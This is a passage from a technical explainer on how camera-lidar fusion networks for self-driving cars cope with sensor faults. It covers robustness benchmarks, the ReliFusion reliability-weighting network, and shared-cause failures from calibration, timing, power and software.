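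In the test where objects lose lidar points, the scores fell by about half. The study describes the test both as removing each point inside an object's box with a probability of 50% and as removing all the object's points with that probability. The second description fits the results better, because CenterPoint's score fell by exactly half and thinning out the points does much less harm. When Beemelmanns and colleagues randomly removed 70% to 90% of all lidar points, the networks they tested kept 85% to 93% of their detection score. If the second description is correct, about half the objects were invisible to lidar but still visible in the images, and the fusion networks recovered few of them.

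Training MVX-Net on the simulated faults improved its detection under camera faults but not under lidar faults. Its average mAP rose from 44.3% to 49.1% with camera faults and fell slightly, from 26.4% to 24.6%, with lidar faults.

The benchmark proposes a useful minimum standard. When one sensor fails, a fusion network should do no worse than a detector that uses only the other sensor. If it does worse, developers should use two separate networks and merge their results.

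Separate networks give developers more components to maintain and are harder to train together. Separate detectors also discard weak evidence. If a distant car leaves eight lidar points and a faint outline in the image, each detector may reject it, while a fusion network can combine the two clues, as in the Bosch study. A car could run a fusion network alongside a separate camera detector, although both would depend on the same camera.

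### Does the weakness persist?

In 2024, Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five leading camera-lidar networks against ten kinds of simulated fault, including fog, snow, missing images and fewer lidar beams. On average, the networks kept between 79.5% and 86.5% of their detection score. This seems much better than the 2022 results.

Part of the difference comes from the detection score. Half of it measures box accuracy, but only for objects the network found, so missing an object does little to lower that half. In the 2022 test where objects lost lidar points, TransFusion's mAP fell by 48%, but its detection score fell by only 24%. The 2024 tests were also less extreme, because they always left at least four lidar beams or a tenth of the points.

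Of the five networks, CMT did best. Its developers had trained it with one sensor or the other randomly missing. SparseFusion, which detects objects in separate camera and lidar branches before combining them, came second. DeepInteraction, which mixes the two sensors' features at an early stage, came last. In simulated fog it kept 58% of its score, while the others kept 75% to 81%. Beemelmanns and colleagues conclude that handling the sensors separately makes a network more robust. This fits the 2022 findings, but the networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

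Some newer networks try to estimate each sensor's reliability. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues describe one, called ReliFusion, in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025). During training, it learns to place matching camera and lidar data close together in an abstract space and corrupted pairs farther apart. It uses the position of each sensor's data in that space to calculate a reliability score between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each sensor's contribution by its score and adds the results.

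With no lidar data at all, ReliFusion reached an mAP of 24.6%. That is a clear improvement on zero, and on the 12.4% of BEVFusion (one of two networks with that name from 2022). Sadeghian and colleagues also added ReliFusion's parts one at a time, which shows where the improvement came from:

| Version of ReliFusion | No lidar | Objects lose lidar points |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new parts | 5.1% | 38.6% |
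| With attention across camera views and earlier frames | 17.2% | 45.4% |
| With two-way exchange between camera and lidar | 20.4% | 50.3% |
| With reliability scores | 24.6% | 53.1% |

The reliability scores added 4.2 percentage points without lidar, while combining camera views and earlier frames added 12.1. Most of the gain therefore came from better use of the images rather than from recognising that the lidar had failed.

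ReliFusion has the same weakness in a milder form. It scores 24.6%, well below DETR3D's 34.9%, so it fails the 2022 minimum standard when compared with a camera detector of that time. StreamPETR, the camera detector in the nuScenes joint-miss count, scores 55.0%. A car that switched to StreamPETR when its lidar failed would probably detect far more than one that relied on ReliFusion.

When individual objects lost their lidar returns, ReliFusion outscored BEVFusion by 2.8 points, almost the same as its lead with intact data. This may be because ReliFusion rates the reliability of a whole sensor at once. A lidar that misses one black car but records everything else normally is still rated reliable, so the rating gives the network no basis for weighting the camera more heavily at that spot.

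A score for each part of the scene could help with this. RAF, which Park and colleagues tested on K-Radar, scores the image this way and came close to the minimum standard when weather covered the whole image. That result doesn't show whether a network could work without lidar. No weighting can restore information that both sensors have lost. VirConv, for example, dropped 31 points when rain was simulated in both camera and lidar data.

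### A one-degree rotation

Separate detectors can still share errors through calibration, which tells the car where each sensor sits and which way it points. The car uses these values to convert every detection into a position on the road. If a sensor's recorded direction is wrong by one degree, the sideways error at 50 m is:

50 m × tan 1° = 0.87 m

Suppose a pedestrian stands 50 m ahead and 0.5 m to the right of the centre of the car's path. A rotation error of 1° to the right would place them 1.37 m from the centre, outside the path of a car 1.8 m wide. The detector has found the person and classified them correctly, but the car may not brake.

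If only one sensor has turned, the others still give the right position. A vote with a 2 m matching limit would treat both positions as the same person and miss the error. Software could detect it by comparing positions for many objects, because the turned sensor would always place them to the same side of where the others do. Possenti and colleagues recommend this kind of consistency check for calibration faults. They warn that each sensor can appear to work normally while such an error grows, and that giving more weight to the better-looking data doesn't correct it. Vibration and ageing cause slow drift, while a knock or a repair can cause a sudden change.

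Comparing the sensors can't reveal a calibration error they all share. Several sensors may sit on one roof frame that has twisted, or a workshop may have aligned all of them to the same wrong reference direction. They then give the same wrong position for an object, which passes every voting rule. To detect the error, the car needs an outside reference, such as a map or its own direction of travel.

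Two of the benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on how much misalignment matters. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, changing the cameras' recorded direction by up to 5° lowered TransFusion's mAP by 0.4 points and MVX-Net's by 10.2. Beemelmanns and colleagues used errors of 1° to 3° in a fifth to three-fifths of the data, and TransFusion kept 69% of its detection score, the lowest share among the five networks.

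The results probably differ because the two tests disturbed different sensors. The first disturbed only the cameras, which TransFusion barely uses. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe their misalignment as also disturbing the lidar data, which TransFusion depends on to find objects. An error of 3° moves a lidar point 50 m away by 2.6 m, which is more than the 2 m matching limit allows. A network can therefore seem immune to calibration errors if a test doesn't disturb the sensor it relies on.

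### Clocks, power and software

A timing error also puts objects in the wrong place. If a sensor's data is a tenth of a second older than its timestamp, a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved 1.4 m in that time. If the car is turning at 20° per second, its direction has changed by 2°, which shifts the estimated position of an object 50 m away sideways by 1.7 m.

As with calibration, a delay in one sensor makes its readings disagree with the others, and software can look for that disagreement. If the clock that timestamps all the sensors is wrong, their readings may still agree even though every position is out of date.

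A sensor can also stop sending new data. Possenti and colleagues built a software toolkit that simulates a camera crash by repeating the last good image, and a lidar or radar crash by sending empty data. An empty point cloud is easy to recognise, but a repeated image looks normal even though it doesn't show a child who has just stepped into the road. The 2022 benchmark froze one sensor's data in half of all frames. Frozen lidar data reduced TransFusion's mAP from 66.9% to 33.4%, while frozen images reduced it by one point.

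Power is a simpler common cause. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours. If they share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, the supply causes almost all the joint failures. Separate supplies would reduce the problem. The car can detect a complete loss of data immediately and use whatever backup it has to stop, but a sensor that points one degree to the side keeps sending data, so the car gets no such warning.

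Software can introduce shared failures in several places. If one computer runs all the detectors, an overload delays them all. A faulty update can change them all at once. Errors can also arise after detection, as in Tempe.

Possenti and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that sensors err independently in some isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. They argue that the assumption can fail for software faults, calibration faults and combinations of faults. For example, fog might weaken the camera and lidar data while a slow drift in alignment makes the remaining data harder to match. They derived such combinations by pairing known faults, not from records of cars in which both had occurred.

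Their classification marks several faults as affecting "all" sensors, including misalignment, wrong timestamps, crashed drivers (the software that passes on a sensor's data) and lost data. This appears to mean that each fault can occur in any type of sensor, not that it affects all of them at once. The electrical faults they list, such as a loose lidar connector, also concern individual sensors. Their software category covers only the programs inside each sensor, not the detection networks or the shared computer.

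The toolkit contains 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It processes each sensor's data separately, and its severity levels haven't been calibrated against real damaged sensors. The published examples illustrate what the faults look like but don't measure how often they coincide. Because users can choose which frames to corrupt, they could freeze all three sensors at once and test how a car's software responds. To find out how often this happens on the road, they would need fault logs from cars in service, with a separate record for each sensor and a clock that the fault hadn't disturbed.
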